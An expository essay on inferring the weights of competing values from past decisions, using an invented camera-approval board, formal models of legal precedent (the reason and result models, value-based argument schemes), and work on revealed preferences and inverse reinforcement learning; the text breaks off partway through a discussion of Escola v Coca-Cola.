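# Inferring the relative weights of competing values from past judgements and applying them to new cases

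## What past judgements can reveal about the weight of values

When people decide many cases, their decisions show how much weight they give one value against another. Inferring the weights of competing values means working backwards from past decisions to the importance of each value, usually to settle a new case. Lawyers do this when they argue from precedent. Economists do it when they study the choices of consumers or public bodies, and computer scientists do it when they want a machine to act on someone's priorities without a full written list of them.

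An invented town board approves or rejects proposals for street cameras. Each proposal specifies the location, the number of cameras, how long the operator will keep the footage, and the price. Cameras may prevent assaults and road injuries, but they also film many people who have done nothing wrong, and the town could spend the money on street lighting instead. Over the years the board has ruled on dozens of proposals, sometimes with a page of reasons and sometimes with only a yes or no. Its members have never agreed on a figure for how much safety makes up for a given loss of privacy. Now a company offers cameras that recognise faces and check them against a police list. The board has never seen a proposal like this, and its members want to know what their earlier decisions imply about it.

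A *value* is something a decision can serve or harm, in this case safety, privacy or low cost. A *factor* is a fact of a case that counts for one side. For example, three assaults at the site last year count for approving a camera, and the fact that it faces bedroom windows counts against it. The *record* is the set of past cases, with their facts, outcomes and any reasons the board gave. A *weight* is a number for how much one unit of a value counts, on a stated scale. The ratio of two weights is a *trade-off rate*, which is how much of one value makes up for the loss of a unit of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines trade-offs in nearly these terms and identifies twelve mistakes that people often make in setting them. A *priority order* ranks reasons by which outweighs which, without a figure for how much.

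An *additive rule* combines weights into a decision. It multiplies each value's score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

total = (safety weight × change in safety) + (privacy weight × change in privacy) + (cost weight × change in cost)

Harms enter as negative changes, and the board approves if the total is above zero. This rule is convenient, but Morton and Fasolo (2009) point out in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* that the additive form rules out interactions in value between criteria. If a point of privacy counted for less at a dangerous site than at a quiet one, no single privacy weight would describe the board's judgements.

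Weights also depend on the units of measurement. If the board's clerk counts injuries per year instead of per decade, the weight on one injury goes up tenfold, even though the board's values haven't changed. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), UK government guidance for policy analysts, warns against deriving weights from importance alone, using the example of buying a family car. Safety matters enormously to the buyers, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does little to distinguish them. The guidance therefore recommends "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the step from the worst option to the best on each criterion matters to them. These weights depend on the options being compared, so anyone applying them to a new list with a wider spread of safety has to rescale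 the safety weight first.

### Rankings of values, rankings of bundles, and numbers

The board could hope to infer from its record a ranking of single values, a ranking of bundles of reasons, or numerical weights.

A ranking of single values gives little information about how to trade them off. If the board knows only that one point of safety matters more than one point of privacy, it can't tell whether to accept a scheme that gains one point of safety and loses three of privacy.

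- With weights of 2 on safety and 1 on privacy, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the board rejects.
- With weights of 5 on safety and 1 on privacy, the total is 5 − 3 = +2, and the board approves.

Safety ranks above privacy on both lines. The same thing happens in the UK guidance's larger worked example, which scores four options from 0 to 100 on four criteria. Option A beats Option C by 85 to 78.5 when the weights are 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, but Option C wins by 83 to 82.5 when they are 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent. The second criterion has the most weight and the first has the next most in both versions, so the order of the two heaviest criteria is not enough to determine which option to pick.

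Real disputes often depend on degree in this way. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses cases that set law enforcement against privacy, where a more serious suspected crime may justify a greater intrusion. Which value prevails depends on how serious the crime is and how great the intrusion is, so neither value simply ranks above the other.

Sometimes a decision-maker doesn't need weights because one option is better on every value at stake. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes an agent committed to both compassion and honesty who must decide how much of one to give up for the other. The standard answer is to choose weights and maximise the weighted total, but the agent may look more closely at the options and find one that is better on both counts. If a supplier offered the camera board equipment that caught more assaults and stored less footage, the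 board could approve it without knowing its own trade-off rate, and would learn nothing about that rate from the decision.

Most decisions compare bundles of values. When the board approved cameras at the bus station, it judged that the safety gain and the shopkeepers' support together outweighed the intrusion and the price together. We can't tell from that ruling whether the safety gain alone would have been enough. The board also can't derive a ranking of bundles from a ranking of single values. If safety has a weight of 3 and privacy and cost each have a weight of 2, a point of safety counts for more than a point of either of the others, but for less than a point of each combined. A priority order over bundles stays close to what the board did, because it needs no arithmetic and no assumption that values add up. But it settles a new scheme only when the old comparisons apply to it.

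Numerical weights are attractive because they cover every mixture of the values they measure, but quite different weights can fit the same record. The boards with safety weights of 2 and 5 would both approve a scheme that gave up one point of privacy for one of safety, and both would reject a scheme that gave up six points of privacy for one of safety. If the record held only schemes like these, we could not tell which board had produced it.

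### Predicting, binding and getting it right

People read a record of past rulings for different reasons. The board's clerk may want to predict the next vote. A new board, elected on a promise of consistency, may want to know what the old board's rulings commit it to. A resident may want to know whether the cameras are justified.

Any regularity in past judgements can be used to forecast later ones. In *What About the Precedent* (2021), researchers at Cambridge and ETH Zürich trained models to classify the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights using the earlier cases that the judges cited. The arguments in those precedents shared 0.38 nats of information with the outcome, while their facts shared only 0.18. (A nat is a unit of information; the higher the figure, the more one thing helps in guessing the other.) This is decent evidence about what is associated with outcomes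 in that court, but it doesn't show which part of a precedent ought to govern a later case.

The weights that best predict a body's choices can differ widely from the weights it ought to use. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (2023, revised 2024) compares the planned route of California's high-speed railway with alternative designs, and infers that the planners put a strong weight on winning political support. Planners who ignored votes would have placed the stations nearer the dense metropolitan areas. Someone forecasting the planners' next route should keep the weight on votes, but someone advising on where the stations ought to go would probably leave it out.

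Past judgements can also bind later ones, though this is unusual outside institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, individuals do not normally feel committed to decide as they did before, and consult their past decisions, if at all, as a short cut to the right answer. Institutions often treat past decisions as a constraint whether or not those decisions were correct. In the common law, courts must follow or distinguish a binding precedent even if they think it wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, describes a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in the case before the court, which later courts must treat as correct. On that view, a judge who would have given privacy more weight must still decide as if the earlier balance was right. However,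 she need not follow every pattern in the record. If the board nearly always approves in election years, that regularity could predict its votes very well without obliging anyone to follow it.

Past rulings are evidence about the right decision, but the strength of that evidence depends on who made them, how well the parties argued, and how much time and information the decision-makers had. More rulings help only if they were good ones. If the board has undervalued privacy from the start, each further decision makes the estimate of that mistaken weight more precise. In that case, a model that predicted every vote correctly would still be a poor guide to where cameras belong, and a sound moral theory of surveillance might predict the votes badly.

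### Four ways for a case to be new

A new case can differ from past cases in several ways, some of which require more additional assumptions than others. The legal scholar Caputo (2026) observes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that values influence a judge's decision more when the new case differs from precedent in important ways, because several rules may then fit the old cases equally well.

The least novel cases combine familiar features in a new way. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) gives a small numerical example about whether a company gained a competitive advantage, measured by the money and time it saved. The factor applied in two precedents, one where the company saved $500,000 and 8 months and another where it saved $100,000 and 24 months. The line through these two points is 4 × money + time = 28, with money in units of $100,000 and time in months,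 so $100,000 is worth four months. A new company that saved $300,000 and 20 months scores 32, so the factor applies, but one that saved $300,000 and 14 months scores 26, so it does not. The method assumes that the boundary is a straight line and that both precedents lie on it, but the precedents don't establish either assumption. A single ruling that saving $400,000 and 13 months, which scores 29, was not a competitive advantage would show that the line is wrong.

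Past judgements are also a weaker guide when a feature of the new case falls far outside its past range. If every approved scheme kept footage for between a week and a month, the record may support a decent estimate of how much an extra day matters. That estimate may not hold for a proposal to keep footage for five years, since nothing in the record shows that the thousandth day counts as much as the tenth. The UK guidance assumes a straight-line relationship between performance and desirability in its "light touch" version and leaves complications such as diminishing returns to the full method.

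Two values may also come into conflict for the first time. Suppose safety has competed with privacy in some schemes and with cost in others, and now the board must decide whether to pay for software that blurs bystanders but does nothing for safety. The board must therefore weigh privacy against cost. Under an additive rule, if one point of safety makes up for two of privacy or four of cost, then one point of privacy is worth two of cost. A ranking that only places safety above privacy and above cost can't settle the choice. The additive rule can't settle it either if the intrusive schemes in the record were always the expensive ones, in fixed proportion, because the board could then infer only the combined weight of privacy and cost from the votes.

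The hardest case is a value absent from the record. Face recognition may misidentify members of some ethnic groups more often than others, but the board's earlier decisions about cameras never involved equal treatment. A rule fitted to those votes has no term for equal treatment and so in practice gives it a weight of zero, although nobody on the board ever decided that it doesn't matter.

Judgements studied one case at a time can also fail to reveal priorities that concern the whole pattern of decisions, such as a wish that harm should not fall disproportionately on one group. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how a learner can infer the decision rule a person wants from their choices between two outcomes in single cases. They prove that these comparisons cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this sort at all, even to a learner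 who knows that they may exist. The board is somewhat better placed, since its members know how they voted before and may refuse a fourth scheme in the same poor district because of the earlier ones. But a clerk who files each scheme without the earlier ones will lose that reason.

The kind of novelty the board faces depends partly on how it describes the case. In one legal case, a manufacturer was held liable after a woman fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. That ruling could be read as covering beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure them if negligently made. Similarly, the board can treat face recognition as a larger loss of privacy than any before, or as a loss of freedom of assembly, which it has never had to weigh.

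### Where the question arose

Common lawyers had argued from decided cases for centuries when the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1967 that the law's principles could not be listed, because they are numberless and shifting and "their weight is all important", a passage quoted in Pomona College's lecture notes *Dworkin on Hart*. The economist Daniel McFadden took up the question after a Berkeley graduate student with data on where California's highway department had put its freeways asked him for help in 1965, as Econlib recounts. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1975) shows how to infer a criterion that an organisation acts as if it were following, without claiming that any official had the weights in mind. The companion paper, McFadden (1976), used the method to test how the California Division of Highways valued indirect costs and benefits and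 whether politics influenced its routes. Of the real cases, this is the closest to the camera board. Machine learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function, the numerical score it is assumed to be maximising, from its behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications that copy an expert, such as a helicopter pilot whose preferences over 24 features researchers recovered from recorded flights, and others that only predict behaviour, such as forecasts of taxi routes. More recent work fits similar models to people's moral judgements, and Flanigan and Si list studies on who should receive a kidney and how to share out donated food.

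## Legal precedent as a ranking of reasons

The method for learning from past decisions that assumes the least comes from legal theory. Lamond viewed precedent as a balance of reasons that later courts must accept. The philosopher John Horty turned this view into an exact test of what those courts may decide, known as the *reason model*. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts gradually build a shared priority order over reasons as each one decides the dispute before it.

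### How a ruling produces a ranking

In the reason model a case has three parts:

- X, the factors present, each of which favours one side or the other
- R, the reason the court gave, which is a set of factors from X that all favour the winner
- s, the side that won

A *reason* here means any set of factors that favour the same side, and adding a factor to a reason never makes it weaker. A court that decides for one side because of R places R above every reason the losing side had in that case. Any larger reason that includes all of R goes above them too. So if U is a reason for the loser and V is a reason for the winner:

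U < V if X contains every factor in U, and V contains every factor in R.

The ranking for a whole record consists of these comparisons from all its cases. It contains a contradiction if one case gives U < V and another gives V < U. When the record has no contradictions, a court may decide a new case for side s because of reason R as long as adding that decision creates none. The record *forces* an outcome if the court has no permitted reason to decide the other way.

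### The crocodile and the assistance dog

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, applies the test to passengers who want to take animals on flights. An airline refuses to carry a man's pet crocodile, and he claims discrimination. There is one factor on each side:

- p1, for the passenger: the animal is on a leash or in a cage.
- d1, for the airline: the animal is a safety or hygiene risk.

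The court decides for the airline because of the risk, which gives {p1} < {d1}.

The next passenger has a dog. It is also leashed and also a risk, but it is her assistance animal, which is a new factor in her favour, p2. The court could decide in several ways:

- For the passenger, because the dog is leashed. This would add {d1} < {p1}, which contradicts the crocodile case, so the court may not do it.
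- For the passenger, because the dog is an assistance animal. This adds {d1} < {p2}, and nothing in the record contradicts it.
- For the airline, because of the risk. This adds {p1, p2} < {d1}, which also contradicts nothing, since the first court compared the risk only with the leash.

So either side can win. If the passenger wins, lawyers say the court has *distinguished* the crocodile case. To do this, the court must include in its reason a factor that favours the passenger and was missing from the earlier case.

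Whatever the court decides about the dog, later courts will have less freedom. Suppose the passenger wins because the dog is an assistance animal, and then someone brings an unleashed assistance dog that is a risk. The only reason for the passenger is p2 and the only reason for the airline is d1. The record already ranks d1 below p2, so the passenger has to win. But if the earlier court had said that its passenger won because her dog was both leashed and an assistance animal, the record would rank d1 only below the pair {p1, p2}, and the later court could decide the unleashed dog's case either way. Courts that include more factors in their reasons bind later courts less, because fewer new cases contain all of those factors.

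The comparisons also don't chain together. Suppose a third court lets an airline refuse an assistance dog because the destination country bans dogs (d3), which gives {p2} < {d3}. The three decisions now rank the leash below the risk, the risk below assistance, and assistance below the ban. If the owner of a leashed pet dog wants to fly to the same country, the reason model leaves his case open, because no single court has compared a leash with a ban. Anyone who gave each factor a numerical weight would have to accept the whole chain and conclude that the owner loses.

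We can also read these rulings as excluding some reasons rather than ranking them. Lamond's account is compatible with the idea that the crocodile ruling excludes the leash as a ground for deciding against the airline when the animal is a risk, however strong a reason the leash might be. Both readings permit the same later decisions, so those decisions can't show which reading is right. The difference still matters for inferring weights, because if the court excluded the leash, its ruling limits what later courts may rely on and is no evidence that the risk was the weightier consideration.

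### Reading the outcome without the reason

Horty also describes a *result model*, which leaves out the reason the court gave and uses only a fortiori inference. A precedent forces an outcome in a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning it has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

We can see the difference by adding one more factor for the airline, d2, that the passenger gave no advance notice of the animal.

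- Precedent: p1, d1 and d2 are present. The animal is leashed, it is a risk, and the passenger gave no notice. The court decides for the airline because of d1, the risk.
- New case: only p1 and d1 are present. The animal is leashed and is a risk, but this time the passenger gave notice.

Under the reason model, the airline must win, because the precedent gives {p1} < {d1} and p1 is the passenger's only reason. Under the result model, the outcome is open, because the new case lacks d2 and is therefore weaker for the airline than the precedent. The missing notice may have been decisive in the precedent. The court said that the risk was enough, but the two models differ on whether later courts must treat that statement as authoritative.

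If the camera board had written that it approved the bus-station cameras because of the safety gain, the reason model would rank that gain above the intrusion and the price together, without counting the shopkeepers' support. Written reasons therefore let us infer a good deal more from a record, provided they were the real reasons.

### How much a record settles

CATO, a program for teaching students to argue about American trade secrets, uses 26 factors, 13 for each side. Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2^26, or about 67 million, possible case descriptions. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* points out that with so many possible descriptions, a court can too easily avoid following a precedent by finding a factor that differs.

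A single precedent may force the outcome in only a tiny fraction of possible cases. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, three factors favoured the plaintiff: he had taken security measures, the product was unique, and the defendant knew that the information was confidential. Two favoured the defendant: the plaintiff had disclosed the recipe in negotiations, and others could work it out from the product. The plaintiff won. Under the result model, this ruling forces a win for the plaintiff only in descriptions that contain all three of his factors and no defendant factors beyond those two. That covers 2^10 × 2^2 = 4,096 descriptions, or one in 16,384 of all possible descriptions. If the court's reason had been only the security measures and the defendant's knowledge, the reason model would force a win in twice as many descriptions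 (8,192, or one in 8,192).

Precedents can settle more when cases are split into issues. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* considers an invented plaintiff who took security measures to protect information that others could have worked out from the product, and whose rival bribed an employee to get it. A court comparing whole cases could distinguish *Mason*, because the defendant there had broken a confidence but had not bribed anyone. But bribery is irrelevant to the narrower issue of whether the information was valuable, and on that issue *Mason* shows that security measures outrank the possibility of working the secret out. Each issue in the paper's scheme depends on at most five yes-or-no factors, so it has at most 32 possible descriptions, and fewer than 150 precedents could settle all the issues. That number is realistic, since an earlier prediction program used over 180 cases.

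The saving comes from structure that the precedents don't supply. Under published legal guidance, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable and its owner has kept it secret. The camera board has no such scheme. If it decided whether the site is dangerous enough and whether the intrusion is acceptable as separate issues, it would be assuming that the danger doesn't affect how much intrusion is acceptable, which is probably false.

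These counts treat every description as equally likely, but real cases cluster. van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, measured how far real datasets behave like bodies of precedent. They treated each row of data as a case, with its features as the facts and its label as the outcome. They used the result model, extended to features that vary by degree, because the rows don't include reasons. In their running example, someone has classified a 30-year-old with five prior offences as being at high risk of reoffending. If youth and prior offences both point towards high risk, then a 24-year-old with ten prior offences must be classified as high-risk too.

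They also define a *consistency percentage*, the share of cases whose outcomes no other case contradicts. Their small illustration has six people:

| Age | Prior offences | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | low risk |
| 35 | 5 | low risk |
| 45 | 4 | low risk |
| 30 | 2 | high risk |
| 35 | 7 | high risk |
| 40 | 3 | high risk |

The 35-year-old with five offences got a low rating, although an older person with fewer offences got a high one. These two cases contradict each other, and the other four (about 67%) are consistent. The record also doesn't settle how to rate a 45-year-old with seven offences, who is older than anyone rated high and has more offences than anyone rated low. No finite list of cases could settle every combination of age and offences, because we can always describe someone who is a year older than the oldest person rated high and has one more offence than anyone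 rated low.

In real data on people assessed by the American risk software COMPAS, van Woerkom and colleagues found much more constraint than one would expect from the trade-secret arithmetic. A relatively small number of "landmark" cases, which set a new precedent relative to the others, forced the outcome of almost all the rest. It helps explain this result that when a record has features on a scale, and everyone agrees which direction favours which side, a single case also covers everybody further along the scale.

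High coverage can also come from a single bad decision. If someone rated a 20-year-old with fifteen prior offences as low-risk, that case would force a low rating for everyone who is at least as old and has no more offences, which is nearly everybody. So the share of forced cases means little without the consistency percentage. The method also assumes that features don't interact. Van Woerkom and colleagues cite a counterexample from earlier work in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they are a reason to go.

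Under the reason model, no earlier approval can force the board to approve the face-recognition proposal, because face recognition is a new factor in favour of refusal. An earlier refusal forces the board to refuse only if the old grounds for refusal are present again and the proposal offers no new advantages. If precedent doesn't settle the case, the board would have to ask which values face recognition affects.

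### Do only rules constrain?

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin hold that a precedent binds later courts only through the rule the earlier court laid down. If the rule in the crocodile case was that airlines may refuse any animal that is a safety or hygiene risk, it covers the assistance dog. A later court must follow that rule or, if the court has the power, overrule it. On their view, a court that "distinguishes" the crocodile case has changed the rule, and a court that can change a rule whenever it dislikes the result is not bound by it.

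The usual reply, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that courts may change a rule only by adding conditions that narrow it, and the narrowed rule must still give the right result in the case it came from and in any later case that relied on it. "Airlines may refuse any risky animal unless it is an assistance animal" passes, because it is narrower than the original and still lets the airline refuse the crocodile. "Airlines may refuse any risky animal that is not on a leash or in a cage" fails, because it would not let the airline refuse the crocodile, which was on a leash or in a cage. Horty proved that courts can reach the same decisions by narrowing rules in this way as by adding to a ranking without contradicting it. A court that distinguishes the crocodile case leaves the comparison of risk and leash intact and adds a comparison of risk and assistance.

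That shows that courts can distinguish precedents and still be constrained, but not that the constraint is strong. A court can distinguish the crocodile case with any new factor on the passenger's side, even a weak one, because the model doesn't test how much the new factor weighs. If the dog's owner had merely bought it a separate ticket, the court could decide for her because of the ticket. Mullins acknowledges that the formal limits on distinguishing are weak, and that legal systems seem to rely on informal ones as well. Alexander and Sherwin's rules would give passengers and airlines more certainty, but they would also bind courts in cases that nobody had considered.

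Their view also changes what we can infer from a ruling. A court might choose a broad rule because airline staff can apply it easily. The rule would then cover assistance dogs even though the court had never weighed a passenger's need for one against the risk, so it would be a mistake to infer the relative weights of need and risk from the rule.

### When factors come in degrees

The reason model depends on a difference between supporting one side less and supporting the other side more. In the example about advance notice, the airline loses a factor when the passenger gives notice, but the passenger doesn't gain one. Horty found that this difference disappears when factors come in degrees, and that the reason model then becomes equivalent to the result model.

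Suppose the camera board approved a scheme because there had been three assaults at the site, and 40 shopkeepers had also signed a petition in favour. A new scheme has three assaults and 30 signatures. If "shopkeepers support it" is a plain factor, it is present both times and was never part of the board's reason, so the board must approve the new scheme. If support is measured on a scale, however, "no more than 30 signatures" counts as a reason for refusal that did not apply to the first scheme, so the board may rely on it to refuse. The same argument works for any feature on which the new scheme is even slightly weaker. The board therefore has to approve only when the new scheme is at least as strong on every scale, which is the result model's test, and the board's stated reason for the first approval no longer makes any difference.

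Horty first suggested restricting the reasons that courts may give, but later revised that view. Another solution is to convert the scales back into plain factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* describes how CATO does this with security measures. Strong measures are a factor for the plaintiff, a complete lack of them is a factor for the defendant, and anything in between favours neither side. With similar cut-offs, a drop from 40 signatures to 30 would not create a new reason. But the choice of cut-offs will be partly arbitrary unless the board recorded where it thought support became significant. The ranking also depends on that choice, not only on the board's decisions.

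A related problem arises with plain factors if the absence of a factor for one side counts as a factor for the other. According to Mullins, Gabriel Broughton showed in 2025 that a very plausible way of adding these "negative factors" leads to the same collapse. Negative factors are sometimes reasonable, as when the lack of a leash seems to count for the airline. But in a trade-secret case, not having bribed anyone hardly counts in the defendant's favour, even though bribery would count against him. Treating absences as factors also means deciding what to do when nobody recorded whether the animal was on a leash.

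### When courts read precedents narrowly

Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by deciding that its rule is narrower than the earlier court said. The old English doctrine of common employment protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. Mullins describes how the House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

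In the airline example, suppose the passenger with the leashed assistance dog won because her dog was an assistance animal. A later court that wants to keep an unleashed assistance dog off a plane could say that she won because her dog was both an assistance animal and on a leash. The precedent then no longer applies to the new case. If courts may do this without limit, they can replace every stated reason with the full list of factors that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model.

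He replies that narrow reading is a limited form of overruling. It removes comparisons from the record, whereas distinguishing adds them, so only courts with the power to overrule should be free to read cases narrowly. Even those courts cannot change who won, rely on a fact absent from the case, or introduce a contradiction into a consistent record. Any outcome that follows a fortiori from the old cases remains forced, however narrowly a court reads them.

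Mullins also suggests that courts should reinterpret related cases together. Suppose another passenger, whose assistance dog was unleashed but had a separate ticket, had won for the same reason. A court could not then say that both passengers won because their dogs were leashed assistance animals. It could still read the first case as depending on the leash and the second as depending on the ticket, but that would look opportunistic. Mullins is inclined to think that coherence makes such readings hard to justify, but he stops short of calling them legally impermissible.

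This is a good defence of the reason model as an account of what courts do, but it makes the extra comparisons less secure than the a fortiori ones. The extra comparisons depend on later courts continuing to accept the first court's reason. Lamond says that courts rarely state the binding reason expressly, and that later courts usually construct it. R is then partly the work of judges who already knew which new dispute they wanted to settle. A reason that several courts have repeated in different circumstances is better evidence of a settled priority than one that appears in a single judgement.

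### Records that contradict themselves

This section has so far assumed that the record is free of contradictions, but real records seldom are. The original test allows a court to decide only in ways that leave the record consistent, so if the record is already inconsistent, the test permits no decision. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) studies a repair that Horty had suggested, which requires only that a decision add no *new* contradictions.

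One of her examples concerns people who moved abroad and asked to change their tax domicile.

- Mr A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only one month there. He lost, because of the short stay.
- Mrs B had also spent only one month abroad, and had a permanent job and a bank account there. She won, because of the job.

The first ruling places the job below the short stay, and the second places it above. Mr C, the next applicant, has a job abroad and has spent one month there, but he also owns a house in his home country. If the court decided for him because of his job, it would place the job above the short stay and the house together. This would create a new contradiction, because Mr A's ruling implies the opposite and Mrs B's ruling gives no support, as she had no house. A decision against Mr C because of his short stay would only repeat the contradiction between the first two rulings,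 so the court must decide against him.

Canavotto proves that this repaired test always leaves a court at least one permitted decision and never requires it to decide for both sides. When either side could win but any decision would contradict some precedent, she suggests counting precedents and treating a decision as better than its rival if fewer precedents oppose it and at least as many support it.

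The rulings on Mr A and Mrs B contradict each other only if we accept the reason that Mrs B's court gave. The outcomes alone are compatible, because she had a bank account abroad and he did not. If a later court read her ruling narrowly, as depending on the job and the bank account together, the contradiction would disappear, and Mr C would still lose. Some contradictions in a record may therefore arise between courts that agree on how much each factor weighs, because a court overstated its reasons.

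Legal systems also have ways to decide which of two conflicting rulings prevails. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, add the court hierarchy and the date of each decision to the model. In their running example, the English High Court faces a new case with three relevant precedents from higher courts. Two favour the plaintiff and one favours the defendant, but only the one for the defendant still binds the High Court. The Supreme Court has since overruled one of the plaintiff's precedents, and the Court of Appeal decided the other contrary to a Supreme Court ruling it was bound to follow.

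The camera board has no board above it, so it could rank its conflicting rulings only by date. Favouring the latest ruling makes sense if the members had changed their minds about privacy. If they were tired when they made it, or had forgotten the earlier scheme, the older ruling may be the better guide to their priorities.

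## Using the values behind precedents to decide cases with new facts

The reason model ranks factors, so a factor that no court has considered usually leaves a case open. We can decide more cases by asking why each factor counts. At the camera board, past assaults count for a camera because approving it serves safety, and bedroom windows count against it because refusing it serves privacy. If the board approved a camera because of the assaults and despite the windows, it seems to have put safety above privacy. That ranking could then decide a proposal with neither assaults nor windows, such as one for microphones at a junction where cars keep hitting cyclists.

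Donald Berman and Carole Hafner brought the idea of deciding new cases by the values behind precedents into research on computer models of legal argument in 1993, and Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor developed it into a method ten years later. *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues, 2013) splits the method into four patterns of argument and illustrates them with three well-known cases about hunting.

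### The fox, the ducks and the fish

In *Pierson v Post*, Post was chasing a fox when Pierson killed it and carried it off. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, Keeble hunted ducks for a living, and Hickeringill maliciously scared them away from Keeble's pond. In *Young v Hitchens*, both men were commercial fishermen, and as Young was closing his nets, Hitchens moved in and took the fish. In each case, the plaintiff was the hunter who had lost his catch.

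| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | none | plaintiff had no possession | defendant |
| *Keeble* | plaintiff was earning a living | plaintiff had no possession | plaintiff |
| *Young* | plaintiff was earning a living | plaintiff had no possession; defendant was earning a living | defendant |

When the plaintiff never had possession, deciding for the defendant promotes legal clarity, because courts would otherwise have no clear test of who owns a wild animal. Deciding for someone who was earning a living promotes economic activity, or livelihood for short.

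The four patterns of argument are:

- *Promotion:* if a factor is present, deciding for the side it favours serves that factor's value.
- *Preference from a case:* if the winner of a precedent had one value on its side and the loser had a different one, the winner's value outranks the loser's.
- *Decision:* if one side's value outranks the other side's value, decide for the first side.
- *Better value:* a preference argument fails if the precedent's winner had a stronger value than the one cited, and a decision argument fails if the opponent has a stronger value than the one cited.

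Young first argues that a decision for him promotes livelihood, while a decision for Hitchens promotes clarity. He then cites *Keeble*, where the same two values conflicted and the plaintiff won, so livelihood outranks clarity. It seems to follow that Young should win.

Hitchens replies with the better-value argument. Young has compared livelihood with clarity, but Hitchens was earning a living too, so clarity is not the best value on his side. A decision for either man serves livelihood, but a decision for Hitchens also serves clarity. Livelihood therefore cancels out, and Hitchens wins on clarity, even though it is the lower-ranked value.

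The reason model would have left this case open. In *Keeble*, the plaintiff's livelihood outweighed his lack of possession, but no earlier defendant had been earning a living. A court could therefore have sided with either Young or Hitchens because of his livelihood. The value method settles the case only by assuming that the two livelihoods count equally.

### Why Keeble won

*Keeble* ranks livelihood above clarity only if livelihood was the reason Keeble won. Bench-Capon and colleagues list only one factor in his favour, but they deliberately leave out the status of the land, and the ducks were on his own pond. They don't list Hickeringill's malice either. If the court also wanted to protect landowners or deter spite, *Keeble* shows only that livelihood and these other values together outrank clarity. A fisherman in open water whose competitor acted without malice could not then rely on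 it.

When several values favour the winning side, the method attributes the decision to the strongest. But we need a ranking to know which value is strongest, which is what we were trying to infer. Other precedents may supply that ranking, though the first few cases in a record can't.

The method also assumes that each factor serves one value. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, tried relaxing this assumption for American trade secret cases. A company that tells outsiders its secret, for example, shows carelessness, spreads the information, and gives competitors a fair way to obtain it. Once factors could serve several values, many precedents implied that a value outranked itself. Only two cases remained usable for one of their ways of building a ranking.

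### How much a factor serves its value

Cancelling out livelihood in *Young* makes sense only if both men had about the same amount at stake. If Young stood to lose a season's income and Hitchens had taken a few fish for his stall, their livelihoods would not cancel out. The camera board's ranking of safety above privacy has the same weakness, because it ignores how much of each is at stake.

One remedy is to grade each factor by how strongly it serves its value, then use precedents to rank the graded values. Bench-Capon and colleagues try this on American cases about warrantless vehicle searches. In *Carroll* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car on the open road. On their reading, the search strongly served urgency, because the car could drive away, while refusing it would have served privacy only weakly. Strong urgency therefore ranks above weak privacy, but *Carroll*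 doesn't settle how strong urgency compares with strong privacy.

In *California v Carney* (1985), police had searched a mobile home in a San Diego car park, where Carney was dealing drugs. The majority treated it as a vehicle, so privacy was weak, urgency was strong, and *Carroll* settled the matter. The dissenting judges pointed out that the police could have obtained a warrant, which brings in a third value, strict observance of the constitution. In an earlier case, *Arkansas v Sanders*, the court had ruled against a search where strong observance and weak privacy together opposed strong urgency. The ranking of values doesn't determine whether observance counts in *Carney*. If it does, *Sanders* favours Carney; otherwise, *Carroll* favours the police.

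Grading also removes much of the advantage of working with values, because it greatly increases the number of comparisons to settle. With five ungraded values, each side has one of 2^5 = 32 possible bundles, so there are about 1,000 comparisons, far fewer than with CATO's 26 factors. If a bundle can contain a weak version and a strong version of each value, each side has one of 2^10 = 1,024 possible bundles, so there are about a million comparisons.

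Someone also has to grade how strongly a case involves each value. In *Carney*, a judge could say that a parked mobile home involves privacy weakly, like a car, or strongly, like a house. Bench-Capon and colleagues observe that a judge who sets a low bar for "strongly" is in effect treating privacy as more important. Two judges could therefore weigh privacy differently but reach the same decision because they also graded the intrusion differently, and we could not tell from their votes alone which weight and grade each had used.

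### When judges find different factors

Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024), in *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*, argue that judges' values also influence which factors they find in a case. Their example is *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a woman's hand and cut it deeply. Justices Gibson and Traynor both found for her. Gibson inferred that the manufacturer had been negligent. Traynor thought manufacturers should be liable even without negligence, because they can best bear the loss.

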